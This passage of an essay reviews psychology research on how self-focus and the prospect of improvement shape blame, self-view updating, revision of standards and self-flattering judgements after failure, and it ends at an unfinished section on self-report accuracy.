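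Participants who saw the late curve may have avoided the task because they doubted they would last the full 2 hours and 10 minutes. That curve offers nothing to someone who might give up after an hour, so avoiding the task would be sensible. This could explain why early progress matters, though not why the effect appeared only under self-focus. Disbelief that a 90% deficiency could be cured in about two hours is a less plausible explanation, because it is even harder to believe that most of it would disappear in half an hour, and the people who saw that curve kept working.

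Psychologists also disagree about why the speed of progress matters. Carver and Scheier later argued that good and bad feelings work like a gauge, indicating how fast a person is approaching a goal. Silvia and Duval favour Duval and Wicklund's view that the bad feeling itself drives people to act. They argue mainly by analogy with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. There is good evidence that this discomfort drives people to act. Both views are compatible with people caring about speed, so the 1992 experiments don't favour either one.

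These experiments measured effort but not blame. Silvia and Duval combine them with the studies of attribution into a single sequence. A person who falls short of a standard looks for the cause and judges whether she can soon close the gap. If she can, she blames herself and tries to change. If she can't, she blames something else and avoids reminders of the gap. If so, someone who is 90% deficient and has a guaranteed but only steady cure should blame something else for the deficiency. This surprising prediction would be a good test of whether the same judgement of speed governs both effort and blame.

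### Testing the argument

The reasoning behind the studies of failure has five steps:

1. A self-focused person compares herself with her standards.
2. If she accepts that a failure was her own doing, she sees a gap between herself and a standard. If she traces it to something else, she doesn't.
3. She also prefers plausible explanations, and the most plausible one is that she caused the failure.
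4. A gap bothers her less if she can soon close it.
5. A less plausible explanation bothers her more than a gap she can soon close, but less than one she can't.

The claim about comparison with standards is the best supported, because many experiments show that self-focus affects people's attempts to meet standards. But experimenters usually supply the standard or select people who already hold it. Silvia and Duval acknowledge that the theory does not specify which standard a person will use when several apply. A pianist who plays with feeling but hits wrong notes would see a failure if she were judging her accuracy, but not if she were judging her expression.

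It is less obvious that blaming something else removes the gap between a person and their standard. If a pianist's standard is simply to pass exams, she falls short of it even when she fails because of a bad piano. The argument works only if her standard is about what sort of pianist she is, so that a result counts against her only when she was responsible for it.

The measurements of state self-esteem are good evidence that people do think this way. Self-focused participants who heard that they were unlikely to improve kept their self-esteem, while those who heard that they could quickly improve felt worse about themselves. The messages alone would probably have had the opposite effect. The result makes sense if the participants with poor prospects protected themselves by blaming something else for their failure, while the others accepted responsibility for theirs.

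Self-esteem, however, is different from an estimate of one's own performance. The experimenters told participants their results, so participants didn't have to judge how well they had done. The experiments therefore don't test whether self-focus and the chance to improve affect how accurately scientists or managers rate their own work.

#### Was the self really the most plausible cause?

In one sense, participants who blamed themselves for the low result were mistaken, because the experimenters had decided in advance who would fail. Those who blamed the task were also mistaken, though somewhat closer to the truth, since the real cause lay outside them. The self-focused people who expected to improve accepted more blame than they deserved, so we can't call them more honest or more realistic than the rest.

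The theory concerns what seemed plausible to the participants, who didn't know that the feedback was false. Even so, it is not clear that they saw themselves as the obvious cause. People who have never tried a task have no record of success or failure on it, and, as Miller and Ross argued, those who expected to do well have some reason to look for an outside cause when they don't. Participants who faced a task made by three strangers had an obvious outside cause to consider.

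The groups low in self-focus offer a way to check this assumption. According to the theory, these people have no discrepancy to avoid, so their explanations should show what seems most plausible to someone without a motive. If they mostly blamed themselves, the assumption is sound. If they mostly blamed the task, the self was not the most plausible cause, and self-focused participants with poor prospects who blamed the task were just giving the same explanation as people without a motive. The answers of self-focused participants with good prospects would then be the ones that needed explaining. The average ratings of the groups low in self-focus would therefore be at least as informative as the contrast between the two self-focused groups.

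A more direct test would vary how plausible the outside cause is. An experimenter could let some participants discover a misprint in the task. If the theory is right, this should make the task easier to blame, and even self-focused people who could easily improve should be more inclined to blame it. If the task looked faultless and everyone else had passed, self-focused people with no hope of improving should find it harder to avoid blaming themselves.

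#### Did the message change what people believed about the task?

Telling people whether they can improve can also suggest to them why they failed. If the pianist's teacher tells her that a week of practice would solve the problem, she can infer that the problem lies in her playing and not in the piano. If the teacher says that practice won't help, she might infer that she lacks talent, or that the exam doesn't measure anything a pianist can learn. The second inference would lead her to blame the exam even if she had no wish to protect herself. So participants in the experiments might have drawn reasonable conclusions from what they were told, and the exact wording could have mattered a good deal.

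The main reason to doubt this explanation is that the groups low in self-focus heard the same two messages, and the messages didn't affect whom they blamed. If the messages were only evidence about the cause of the failure, they should have been just as useful to people who weren't in front of a camera.

This argument is good but not decisive, because people who are thinking about themselves may pay more attention to what they are told about themselves. A participant facing a camera might take a remark about her prospects seriously and think about what it implies, while one absorbed in the task might barely notice it. An experimenter could test this by asking all participants how likely they thought they were to improve and how fair they thought the task was. If self-focus changed their answers, the participants may have been reasoning from different beliefs. If it changed only whom they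 blamed, the case for a motive would be much stronger.

#### Why did low self-focus remove the effect?

According to the theory, people who aren't comparing themselves with a standard have no gap to worry about, so they have no reason to care whether they could close it. Silvia and Duval take the absence of any effect among these participants as a sign that both systems must be operating.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that people who are not self-focused may care less about a laboratory task, so neither the failure nor the chance to improve matters much to them. This is close to the theory's own explanation but doesn't require a separate comparison system. If it is right, anything else that made participants care about the task, such as a prize, should have the same effect as a camera.

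The camera may also have made participants think they had an audience. Admitting a fault looks good if one is about to correct it but bad if it is permanent, so participants who thought that someone might watch the recording could have accepted or avoided blame to make a good impression. Those without a camera would have had nobody to impress. Self-esteem fell among the people who blamed themselves, which counts a little against this explanation because it suggests that they meant what they said, but they might also have reported low self-esteem to seem modest. Repeating the experiment with a small mirror instead of a camera would help to settle the question.

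Concern for an audience would also explain why people high in self-focus and low in hope blamed others. But in the experiment with the three fictional strangers, these participants blamed the negative members of the group for their own failure, which doesn't fit that explanation very well because people who want to make a good impression usually avoid criticising others.

#### How much is settled in advance?

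The weakest step in the argument is its ranking of discomforts. For the theory to work, an implausible explanation must bother people more than a gap they can soon close, but less than one they can't. Nobody seems to have measured these discomforts separately, so the main evidence for the ranking is the pattern of blame it is supposed to explain. If self-focused people with poor prospects had blamed themselves, a defender of the theory could have replied that the outside explanation was too implausible in that case.

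The theory therefore allows the amount of blame-shifting to vary, but it limits how a chance to improve can affect it. However large the drawbacks are, making a failure easier to repair should never make a self-focused person less willing to accept it as her own. The studies from 1983 to 2002 all agree with this prediction, whereas the earlier mirror and camera experiments gave conflicting results.

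However, Shelley Duval was an author of all of these studies, and agreement within one research group is weaker evidence than agreement between several. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024) later tested a related idea in *Exploring asymmetries in self-concept change after discrepant feedback* and found no evidence that the opportunity to improve affects whether people revise their self-view more after good news or bad news.

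## A 2024 test of whether the chance to improve changes how people take feedback

Franziska Brotzeller and Mario Gollwitzer wanted to resolve a contradiction in research on updating, which is how much people revise their view of themselves after feedback. They did not set out to test the Duvals' theory.

In a typical updating study, people rate themselves, receive feedback that differs from their rating, and then rate themselves again. Suppose a pianist rates her sight-reading at 50 out of 100. A test result of 70 would raise her rating to 56, but a result of 30 would lower it to 40. Both results are 20 points from her original rating, so she gives more weight to bad news, which is called a negativity bias. Giving more weight to good news is called a positivity bias. Neither term implies that she is irrational.

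Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2022) found positivity biases when people received feedback on qualities such as intelligence or beauty. Ertac (2011) found a negativity bias when people received feedback over several rounds of maths and verbal problems. Müller-Pinzler and colleagues (2019) also found a negativity bias when they had people estimate the properties of objects and gave them fake scores after each round.

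Müller-Pinzler and colleagues suggested that the chance to improve explains the difference. People who think a quality is fixed dismiss bad news about it because it hurts and is of no use, but if they think they can improve, they can use it to decide what to work on. Intelligence and looks seem hard to change, whereas people may expect to get better at a task they repeat. This resembles the Duvals' theory, except that self-focus plays no part in it. But the studies also differed in what they measured, how often people got feedback and from whom, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

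### Three studies in which bad news counted for more

Brotzeller and Gollwitzer ran four studies, with 1,438 people in the main analyses. In the first, 239 people recalled the last time they had received feedback that was better or worse than their own opinion. Those who recalled worse feedback reported a stronger intention to rethink their view of themselves, by about 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Selective memory could explain this result, since many more people recalled better feedback than worse, and people may be more likely to remember criticism that shook them.

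The second study avoided this problem by assigning feedback at random. The 373 participants rated their spatial ability, worked on timed puzzles and received false scores about 5 or 20 percentage points above or below their self-rating. On a nine-point scale, bad news changed their self-ratings about 0.3 points more than good news did. Receiving feedback three times rather than once made no reliable difference, so a negativity bias doesn't require repeated feedback.

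Brotzeller and Gollwitzer measured how far each self-rating moved, regardless of direction, so a person who lowered her rating after good news counted the same as one who raised it by the same amount. Some participants probably did lower their ratings after good news. The average rating fell by 0.31 points, even though about half the participants had heard good news. If everyone had moved toward their feedback, the reported amounts of change imply a fall of only about 0.15 points.

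Participants had two minutes for each set of 18 to 20 puzzles, and struggling with them could by itself have lowered their opinion of their spatial ability. This would add to the change after bad news and reduce the change after good news, even if participants gave both the same weight.

In the third study, 373 people received their real scores on a short version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Each item shows a photograph of the area around a person's eyes, and the participant chooses which of four emotions the person feels. Self-ratings again moved about 0.3 points more after bad news.

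Real scores make the feedback more natural, but the study used an odd comparison to decide which scores were good news. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer converted each self-rating to a percentage and compared it with the percentage of correct answers. Someone who rated herself at 50% and got 60% right counted as receiving good news. If most people get 70% right, though, her score was below average, and she would have some reason to lower her rating.

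### Telling people whether they can improve

The fourth study directly tested whether the chance to improve changes how people take feedback. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer preregistered it, recording their predictions, rules for excluding participants and planned analysis in advance. They predicted that people who thought they could improve would give more weight to bad news, and that people who thought they couldn't would give more weight to good news.

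Participants rated their ability to recognise emotions, took the same eyes test and saw their real score beside their self-rating. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer then immediately gave them one of two messages, chosen at random, about supposed research findings. One said that "people can change their ability to do this" and that those who train do better on later tests. The other said that people "can hardly change" it and that training doesn't raise later scores. Participants then rated their ability again and answered questions about how much they thought they could improve it.

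The main analysis included 453 of the 548 people who completed the study. Most of them seem to have absorbed the messages. On a nine-point scale of how improvable the ability seemed, the group told that training works averaged 5.94 and the other group averaged 4.45, a difference of 0.93 standard deviations.

Bad news again had more effect than good news. The difference was about 0.76 points on the nine-point scale, larger than before. The message did not reliably change this bias (interaction *B* = −0.04, *p* = .449, 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06).

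Those figures are easier to interpret as points on the rating scale. For feedback that differed from the self-rating by an average amount, the regression implies

extra change after bad news = 0.76 − 2*Bm*

where *m* is 1 for people told that they could improve and −1 for people told that they hardly could. The table applies this to the estimate and to both ends of the interval, treating the 0.76 as exact.

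| Value of *B* | Extra change, told they can improve | Extra change, told they hardly can |
|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| −0.04 (the estimate) | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Every figure in the table is well above zero, so the study is strong evidence against the prediction that people who are told they can hardly improve will give more weight to good news, at least for this ability and these messages. It is much weaker evidence that the chance to improve makes no difference, because the data do not exclude the top row, where the bias is twice as large among people who were told they could improve.

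The messages may also have been too mild. People told they could hardly improve still averaged 4.45, not far below the midpoint of the scale, so many may have thought some improvement was possible. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer suggest that a future study might have to convince people they can't improve at all.

### Why this is not a replication of the 2002 experiments

According to the Duvals, a message about improvement should matter only to self-focused people. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer neither manipulated self-focus, for example with a mirror, nor measured it, so their result can't count for or against this part of the theory. If most participants were thinking about the photographs, the theory predicts this result. But participants had just rated themselves and seen their rating beside their score, which could easily have turned their attention to themselves.

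The 2024 test also differed from the 2002 experiments in what counted as bad news. In 2002, participants heard that they had failed. In 2024, bad news was a score below the participant's self-rating. Someone who rated herself at 35% and got 40% right therefore had good news, though she may still have felt that she had failed if her standard was 80%. A score of 90% was bad news for someone who expected 95%, but that person may have been quite satisfied.

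The studies also measured different outcomes. Duval and Silvia asked people what had caused their failure, whereas Brotzeller and Gollwitzer asked people to rate their ability again. A pianist can blame a bad exam on her own lack of practice without thinking any less of her talent. A message that practice helps could make her more willing to accept the blame, but also make the result seem a weaker sign of her ability. These effects would push her self-rating in opposite directions and could cancel out.

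In *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026) used a single task to measure how students updated their beliefs about their ability and how they explained their results. They analysed data from 64 students who repeatedly estimated things such as the height of a house or the weight of an animal. Before each estimate, students predicted how they would rank against other students, and afterwards they saw a ranking that the researchers had programmed in advance. For two of the four kinds of question, the researchers warned students that the computer might alter the result and asked after each result whether it had, so that blaming the computer was an external attribution.

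Mayer and colleagues modelled the students' expectations with a standard learning rule:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (feedback − old expectation)

The learning rate α is 0 if a person ignores feedback and 1 if she adopts it completely. The median was 0.24 for results worse than expected and 0.11 for results better than expected. At these rates, a student who expected to be at the 50th percentile would drop to about 45 after a result of 30, but rise only to about 52 after a result of 70. The full model also gives less weight to very high and very low results. When students thought the computer had altered a result, they changed their expectations about half as much.

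Students also suspected the computer more often when the result was worse than expected, yet bad results still changed their expectations more than good ones did. Mayer and colleagues therefore found a self-serving bias in explanation and a negativity bias in updating in the same people. The sample was small, and the researchers changed their planned analysis after a different model fitted better, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the experiment is a good reason not to infer how people explain failure from how they update their expectations.

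It also suggests that Brotzeller and Gollwitzer could have missed a fairly large effect on how often people blame something else for bad news. Suppose that telling people they can't improve raises the share who do so from 30% to 50%. If blaming something else halves the change in a person's self-rating, the average change shrinks by only about 12%. Self-ratings in the fourth study moved by 0.89 points on average, so 12% is about a tenth of a point, which a study of that size would probably not detect.

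### Traits that people think they can change

Several older studies did find that people treat information about themselves differently if they think they can change. In a 1995 experiment, David Dunning led people to believe that a trait called integrative orientation was either changeable or fixed, and looked at what information they sought about themselves. According to Dauenheimer, Stahlberg and colleagues (2002) in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Verification, or Self-Assessment*, people who thought the trait was changeable wanted accurate information, while those who thought it was both fixed and important wanted flattering information.

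Dauenheimer and colleagues then examined three reactions in one experiment. They asked 144 students in Mannheim how assertive they were and how much they could change this, gave them a supposed test of assertiveness, and randomly told each student that they were in the top 15% or the bottom 30% of the population.

Students who heard bad news felt worse if they thought their assertiveness was fixed. Their mood score (positive feelings minus negative ones) averaged 0.12, compared with 0.79 for those who thought they could change. After good news, the two groups felt about the same. This supports the Duvals' assumption that a shortcoming is less painful if one can correct it.

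The 2024 result seems to conflict with the 2002 experiments, in which self-esteem fell among self-focused people who expected to improve but not among those who didn't. The tasks may explain the difference. People who failed in 2002 could blame the task, but the students in Mannheim had described their own behaviour in a questionnaire, so they had less opportunity to blame anything else. Those who thought they couldn't change may have felt worse about the bad news because they had no good excuse.

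The students' judgements of the test fit the theory less well. Among students who considered themselves unassertive, those who thought the trait was fixed rated bad news as more accurate than good news, with averages of 4.25 and 3.03 on a seven-point scale. Those who thought they could change rated good news as more accurate, with averages of roughly 4.5 for good news and 3.6 for bad. If people accept bad news more readily when they can improve, the second group should have found it more convincing than the first group did.

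However, students who thought they could change preferred a further test with feedback to one without it, by 5.82 to 4.48. The others had no clear preference. So believing that they can change may make bad news less painful for people and make them more curious about where they stand, but still leave them inclined to doubt a low score.

Other results agree more closely with Dunning's. In *Biases in self-evaluation*, Rothermund (2005) told psychology students that certain attributes helped or harmed academic success. Students claimed more of an attribute they saw as stable if it was supposed to help, but more of one they saw as controllable if it was supposed to do harm, which looks like self-criticism. *Mnemic neglect and self-threat* (2005) reports that people remembered threatening feedback about themselves poorly when it concerned traits they couldn't change, but not when it concerned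 traits they could.

In a much larger study, *Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect* (2020), 1,573 American online workers rated how well 149 traits described them and other people. They rated desirable traits as more typical of themselves than of others, especially when the traits were controllable. Rothermund's results would instead suggest that people are more modest about controllable traits.

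The two findings may be compatible. People may like to claim good qualities that they are responsible for, since being punctual is more to a person's credit than being tall. Claiming a good quality is different from responding to news that one has fallen short. The online workers received no feedback and had no failure to explain.

A further difficulty is that Dauenheimer and colleagues measured beliefs about change instead of assigning them. A person might decide she can become more assertive because it is comforting to think so. El-Alayli and Gabriel (2007), in *To Prove or to Improve*, asked which motives distort people's beliefs about how controllable their personalities are. If wishful thinking influences these beliefs, a correlation between them and reactions to feedback doesn't show that the beliefs caused the reactions. Dunning's experiment and the 2024 study are less open to this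 problem because the researchers decided what participants would hear.

### Newer studies of good and bad news

Brotzeller and Gollwitzer's starting contradiction is still unresolved. Elder (2023) found that people in a brain scanner learned faster from positive than from negative social feedback about their traits. In *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* (2025), self-ratings rose by an average of 0.38 points after positive feedback and fell by an average of 0.20 after negative feedback. The sample was small, though, and the fall could have been due to chance.

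By contrast, Mayer and colleagues found a negativity bias with test results, as did *Aberrant insula activity to negative and reduced learning from positive feedback* (2026), which compared people with and without depression. People may therefore treat others' opinions of them differently from scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier findings of positivity bias included some with feedback about intelligence.

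García-Arch, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) make a more promising argument in *Beyond the Positivity Bias*, that how people take feedback depends on whether it agrees with their existing view of themselves. Most people think well of themselves, so good feedback usually agrees with that view, and an apparent preference for good feedback may partly be a preference for feedback that confirms what they already believe.

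*Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs* (2025) supports this. People who began with lower expectations of their performance gave more weight to bad news, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.33 in two conditions. The pattern also held, slightly more weakly, when they judged another person's ability, so it can't be only a way of protecting or criticising oneself.

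This might explain Brotzeller and Gollwitzer's results too. In their three studies of actual change, average self-ratings began between 4.94 and 5.65 on a scale whose midpoint is 5. Few people have a high opinion of their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, so few participants had a flattering belief that positive feedback could confirm. If so, the bias would depend mainly on how confident people were beforehand, and telling them about training would make little difference.

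Brotzeller and Gollwitzer suggest instead that bad news may seem more informative because it is rarer and more extreme. The depression study is some evidence against this, because participants learned faster from bad news about themselves but not about someone else. If bad news seemed more informative in general, they should have learned faster from it in both cases.

Participants may also have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. In a dissertation covering nine studies, Brotzeller (2025) found that this contributed to the results under some conditions but could not explain them as a whole. The negativity bias again appeared whether or not people heard that they could improve.

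### The replication record

No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of the 2002 experiments, or of the 1970s experiments that used mirrors and cameras to study how people explain outcomes. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public record of replication attempts. In August 2026, its list for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where Duval and Silvia published their experiments, included neither the 2002 paper nor any older study on self-focus and attribution. The list can miss an attempt, particularly an unpublished one, but it would probably include a well-known replication.

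Researchers have retested other effects of self-focus, with mixed results. *The Mirror Effect* was a preregistered attempt to repeat a finding that people recognise suicide-related words faster in front of a mirror. The planned analyses, with 150 participants, showed no such effect. *Self-Awareness, Perspective-Taking, and Egocentrism* reports results consistent with earlier evidence that self-focus helps people consider another person's point of view. Neither study directly concerns blame, but the failed replication is a reason not to assume that mirror effects are robust.

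Social science findings that haven't been retested have only moderate odds of holding up. According to Replication Index, a website about the reliability of research, Tyner and colleagues reported in 2026 that only about half of originally significant claims replicated. The same group obtained the 2002 result more than once, which counts in its favor. But the result depends on an interaction, and detecting interactions reliably requires large samples.

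If the message about improvement shifted blame by 0.8 standard deviations among self-focused people (a large effect) and not at all among the rest, an experiment with four equal groups would need about 200 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. If the shift were 0.5 standard deviations, it would need about 500.

Without the sample sizes of the 2002 experiments, it is hard to judge how convincing their results are. If the groups were about as small as Mannheim's, with 17 to 19 people each, an experiment with four groups would detect even the large effect only about 40% of the time. Repeated success with such small groups would suggest either that the effect is very large or that some unsuccessful experiments went unpublished. The same results would be much more convincing if the groups had 50 people or more.

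A good replication would therefore randomly assign several hundred people to work with or without a small mirror, tell them they had failed, and say they could improve either within minutes or not at all. It should ask them to explain the failure and rate their ability again, because Mayer and colleagues' results suggest that people can make excuses for a bad result and still think less of themselves.

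## Changing the standard after falling short

Suppose the pianist fails her exam because she hit eight wrong notes. She can blame herself, the piano or whoever set the exam, but she can also decide that examiners care too much about wrong notes and that expression matters more. Changing her standard in this way removes the discrepancy, so she accepts the result and her part in it but no longer thinks it makes her a poor pianist.

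Duval and Wicklund did not predict in 1972 that people would change their standards after falling short. Silvia and Duval explain that, under the original theory, people would change whatever was easiest, and behaviour was assumed to be easier to change than a settled idea of what is correct. But if people simply want the self and the standard to match, it shouldn't matter which one changes.

### The prose-copying experiments

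Dana, Lalwani and Duval published two experiments on this in 1997. Participants copied out prose under high or low self-focus. The experimenters told all of them that they had missed the standard for the task, then led half of them to think about the standard and the other half to think about their own performance.

Self-focused people who thought about the standard judged it more harshly, moved it towards their own score and did not try to do better on a second attempt. Those who thought about their performance instead did not change the standard and worked hard to reach it. When self-focus was low, what people thought about made no difference.

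Duval and Lalwani (1999), in *Objective self-awareness and causal attributions for self-standard discrepancies*, proposed that attention has this effect by changing what people blame. The experimenter directed participants' attention only by repeating either their score or the standard. After a second attempt at copying, participants said what had caused the gap between their score and the standard, whether they wanted to change the standard, and in which direction. Self-focused people who had heard the standard again blamed it, moved it towards their own score and made no effort to meet it. Those who had heard their score again blamed themselves and tried harder.

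This result complicates the Duvals' rule that people blame themselves when they can soon improve. Everyone had a second attempt coming, and so some chance to improve, yet half of the self-focused participants blamed the standard. The Duvals' comparison of two discomforts can explain this. Even if the gap bothers a participant only a little (*D* = 1), thinking about the standard might make it seem so likely to be at fault that blaming it bothers her even less (*I* = 0.5). She then blames the standard even though she could improve.

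Duval and Lalwani's proposal that blame comes before effort is less certain, because they asked about blame only after the second attempt. A participant who had made no effort and fallen short again might have blamed the standard to justify giving up. The experiment shows that attention affected both blame and effort, but not which of them affected the other.

The experimenters also chose the standard. Few people care deeply about a target for copying prose, so dropping it is easy. A pianist who has tried for ten years to play accurately may find it much harder to decide that accuracy doesn't matter.

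Silvia and Duval think earlier researchers missed this effect partly because of their equipment. A mirror usually stays in front of participants for the whole session, which keeps their attention on themselves and encourages self-blame. Participants are likely to blame the standard only if something draws their attention to it after they fail.

Lowering a standard can be reasonable. Silvia and Duval give the example of therapists who help people abandon impossible standards, such as the belief that everyone should always like them. The experimenters set the copying target arbitrarily, so nobody can tell whether the participants who lowered it were being self-serving or sensible.

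### Revising what counts as moral

In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) found a similar effect with moral standards. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes their basic procedure. A participant sits alone and divides two tasks between herself and a stranger. One task is easy and can earn a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other is dull and earns nothing. The stranger, who does not exist, will supposedly never know that anyone made a choice.

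In an earlier set of studies, *In a Very Different Voice*, 16 of 20 people took the better task for themselves, although only one said afterwards that this was moral. When the experimenters suggested flipping a coin, 10 of 20 people did so, and nine of them ended up with the better task. With a fair coin, at least nine of ten people would win only about 1% of the time, so some of them probably ignored the result or flipped again.

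In 1999, Batson and colleagues first labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could be confused about who had won, but the results were still unfair. They became fair when participants made the decision in front of a mirror, as the theory of self-focus predicts.

The third 1999 study varied whether participants had a moral standard in mind beforehand. The experimenters told half of them that most participants thought giving the other person the better task was the most moral choice. In this half, facing a mirror increased the share who gave the better task away. Nobody who faced a mirror but heard nothing about morality did so.

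Participants then said what they thought was the most moral way to assign the tasks. Among those who faced a mirror, nearly 92% of the people who had heard the standard said it was to give the other person the better task, compared with 25% of those who had not. Batson and colleagues conclude that self-focus leads people to follow a standard they already have in mind, but that if they have none in mind, it leads them to adjust their standards to fit what they did.

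The gap between 92% and 25% probably exaggerates how much people revised their standards. People in the 92% group had just heard that most others held this view, and some may have repeated it. A fairer comparison is with people who had neither a mirror nor a stated standard, such as the 20 in the earlier study. Only one of them called taking the better task moral. According to Sie, four people in the 1999 mirror group said that keeping the better task was the most moral choice, five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks, three favoured a random method and three favoured giving the better task away. (Sie puts the group at 14 people, but these answers add up to 15.) An increase from one person to four fits self-serving revision, but the numbers are very small and come from separate experiments.

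The most common answer, that there was no right way, also differs from calling a selfish choice moral. Sie argues that it may even be correct. If two people kneel to pick up a stranger's groceries and spot a bracelet at the same moment, they seem to have an equal claim to it. But if one of them arrived first and saw it alone, she has no obvious duty to toss a coin with the other. A participant whom the experimenters happened to put in charge might reasonably think she was like the person who arrived first, so she may never have had a firm standard to revise.

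It is also unclear whether the people who called their own choice moral believed it. In the third of four studies in *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?*, people were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide their payoffs only if they could fudge the result. People who insist on being able to cheat probably know what they are doing. Some of Batson and colleagues' participants may likewise have been defending themselves to the experimenters rather than changing their minds.

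### Why timing matters

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict. Copyists changed the standard when the experimenter drew attention to it, whereas people dividing tasks seem to have changed it when nobody mentioned it. Silvia and Duval attribute the difference to timing. The copyists heard about the standard immediately after failing to meet it, so they associated it with an unpleasant experience and saw it as the cause. The people dividing tasks heard about the moral standard before they had done anything wrong, and could avoid falling short of it by giving up a raffle ticket. Those who heard nothing took the ticket, and when the experimenters later asked what was moral, it was too late to choose differently, but they could still change their view of what was right.

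If a teacher warns a pianist a month before an exam that more than three wrong notes means a fail, the pianist can practise until she makes three or fewer. She is more likely to think the limit is absurd if an examiner first mentions it after she has played eight wrong notes.

This explanation is plausible, but the standards differed in kind as well as timing. One was a target for copying, and the other was a claim about what most people consider right. A cleaner test would give the same standard to one group before the task and to another group afterwards, with and without a mirror. The mirror would be important because a reminder alone may not be enough. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, found no support for the idea that people falsify coin flips because social standards aren't prominent enough in their minds.

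### Defining success after a failure

People can also protect themselves by adjusting their idea of what success requires. Dunning and colleagues' therapist experiment showed that people do this when they are about to perform. Two further experiments by the same team tested the effect of failure.

In the first of these, 24 students took a test of "integrative orientation", in which they had to find a word linking three others (*memory* links *elephant*, *lapse* and *vivid*). The experimenters said graduate schools would soon use such tests, and that the ability hardly changes: "either you have it or you don't." Some students got easy items and were told they were in the top 15% nationally, while the rest got hard items and were told they were in the bottom 30%.

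During a break, the students filled in a questionnaire, supposedly for a graduate student's research. It described someone who had been married for 25 years and asked how much each of that person's characteristics, such as being the youngest child or having a distant father, had helped the marriage. Students who had failed rated the characteristics they shared with this person 0.67 standard deviations more helpful than those they didn't share. Among students who had succeeded, the difference was 0.11.

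The students might have adjusted their descriptions of themselves instead of their ideas about marriage. To rule this out, Dunning and colleagues had 20 other students choose their most and least characteristic traits one or two weeks before the experiment. These students thought more highly of a stranger who had their own traits than of one who had the traits they lacked, but only after failing. They showed no such preference when the strangers had another participant's most or least characteristic traits, so the similar stranger was not simply more likeable.

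Both samples were small, and in both experiments the difference between failure and success only just reached statistical significance. If the true effects were as large as the observed ones, each experiment had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. No group skipped the test, so success may have made people less self-serving than usual, rather than failure making them more so.

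These students were not revising the standard they had failed to meet, because marriage has nothing to do with word puzzles. It is as if the pianist failed her exam and then decided that youngest children like her make the best spouses. The experiments suggest that failure makes people look for something else to feel good about, which is a different way of coping from lowering the standard. Dunning and colleagues did not manipulate self-focus, and they told everyone that the ability was fixed, so the results can't show whether either mattered.

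### How two drivers can both be above average

People can more easily adopt a flattering definition of a trait if the trait is vague. In 1989 Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people rate themselves too favourably on traits that can describe many kinds of behaviour, but found no discernible bias for traits like punctuality, which leave little room to disagree about what counts.

*Idiosyncratic trait definitions* links this vagueness to changing standards. Participants whom experimenters led to describe themselves more favourably tended to do so by revising their idea of the trait.

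Most people can also be above average by their own definitions without anybody misjudging their skills. Suppose half the drivers in a town are like Ana, who is patient but has poor car control, and half are like Ben, who has excellent control but little patience. Ana thinks good driving is 75% patience and 25% control, while Ben thinks the reverse.

| | Patience | Control | Overall, by Ana's definition | Overall, by Ben's definition |
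|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Town average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Ana and Ben each score 70 by their own definition of a good driver, 10 points above the average, and so does everyone else in town. But Ana and Ben each consider the other a below-average driver.

Suppose Ben used to give the two skills equal weight, which made him exactly average at 60. After failing an advanced driving test for impatience, he decides that control is what counts, and his score rises to 70 although he drives as he did before. Experts can do much the same when they reinterpret a failed forecast as nearly right.

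Real drivers resemble Ana and Ben to some extent. In *I am a better driver than you think*, Roy and Liersch (2013) asked 88 students to rank seven driving skills by importance and then rate themselves on each from 0 to 100. The students rated themselves 81 on average for the skill they considered most important and 63 for the one they considered least important. People may work hardest at the skills they value, so this difference need not be self-flattery.

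In another experiment, Roy and Liersch gave some of 304 students a safety organisation's ten-point description of good driving. Students without the description placed themselves at the 72nd percentile on average and thought others would place them about five points lower. Just reading the description barely changed this gap. When the researchers told students to use it, the gap shrank to about one point, but those students still placed themselves at the 69th percentile. Differing definitions may therefore explain why people expect others to disagree with their self-ratings, but they explain little of why these students rated themselves so highly, unless the students also interpreted the shared description differently.

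Other researchers have found larger effects. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* describes a study in which drivers' overplacement fell substantially when they rated specific skills instead of driving in general. In *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, Logg, Haran and Moore found that wanting to see oneself positively inflates better-than-average beliefs, but less so when standards or definitions are clearer. A limit of three wrong notes makes it hard for the pianist to call herself accurate after hitting eight, though she can still decide that accuracy isn't what makes a good pianist.

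## Whether self-focus makes self-reports more accurate

A pianist who knows she hit eight wrong notes can keep her standard, accept the blame and still tell a friend she hit five. In 1977, John Pryor, Frederick Gibbons, Robert Wicklund and colleagues tested whether facing a mirror makes people report such facts more accurately. They asked students for their scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and compared the answers with the real scores. Students facing a mirror reported their scores more accurately than students without one, and the difference was greatest among those with low scores.

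Results like this led many psychologists to believe that self-focus improves self-knowledge. If that is right, self-focus should reduce overestimation. The SAT experiment is unusually good evidence in that students' real scores are on record, but it is an odd test of self-knowledge because most students have already seen their scores and only have to repeat them.

### Forgetting and exaggerating

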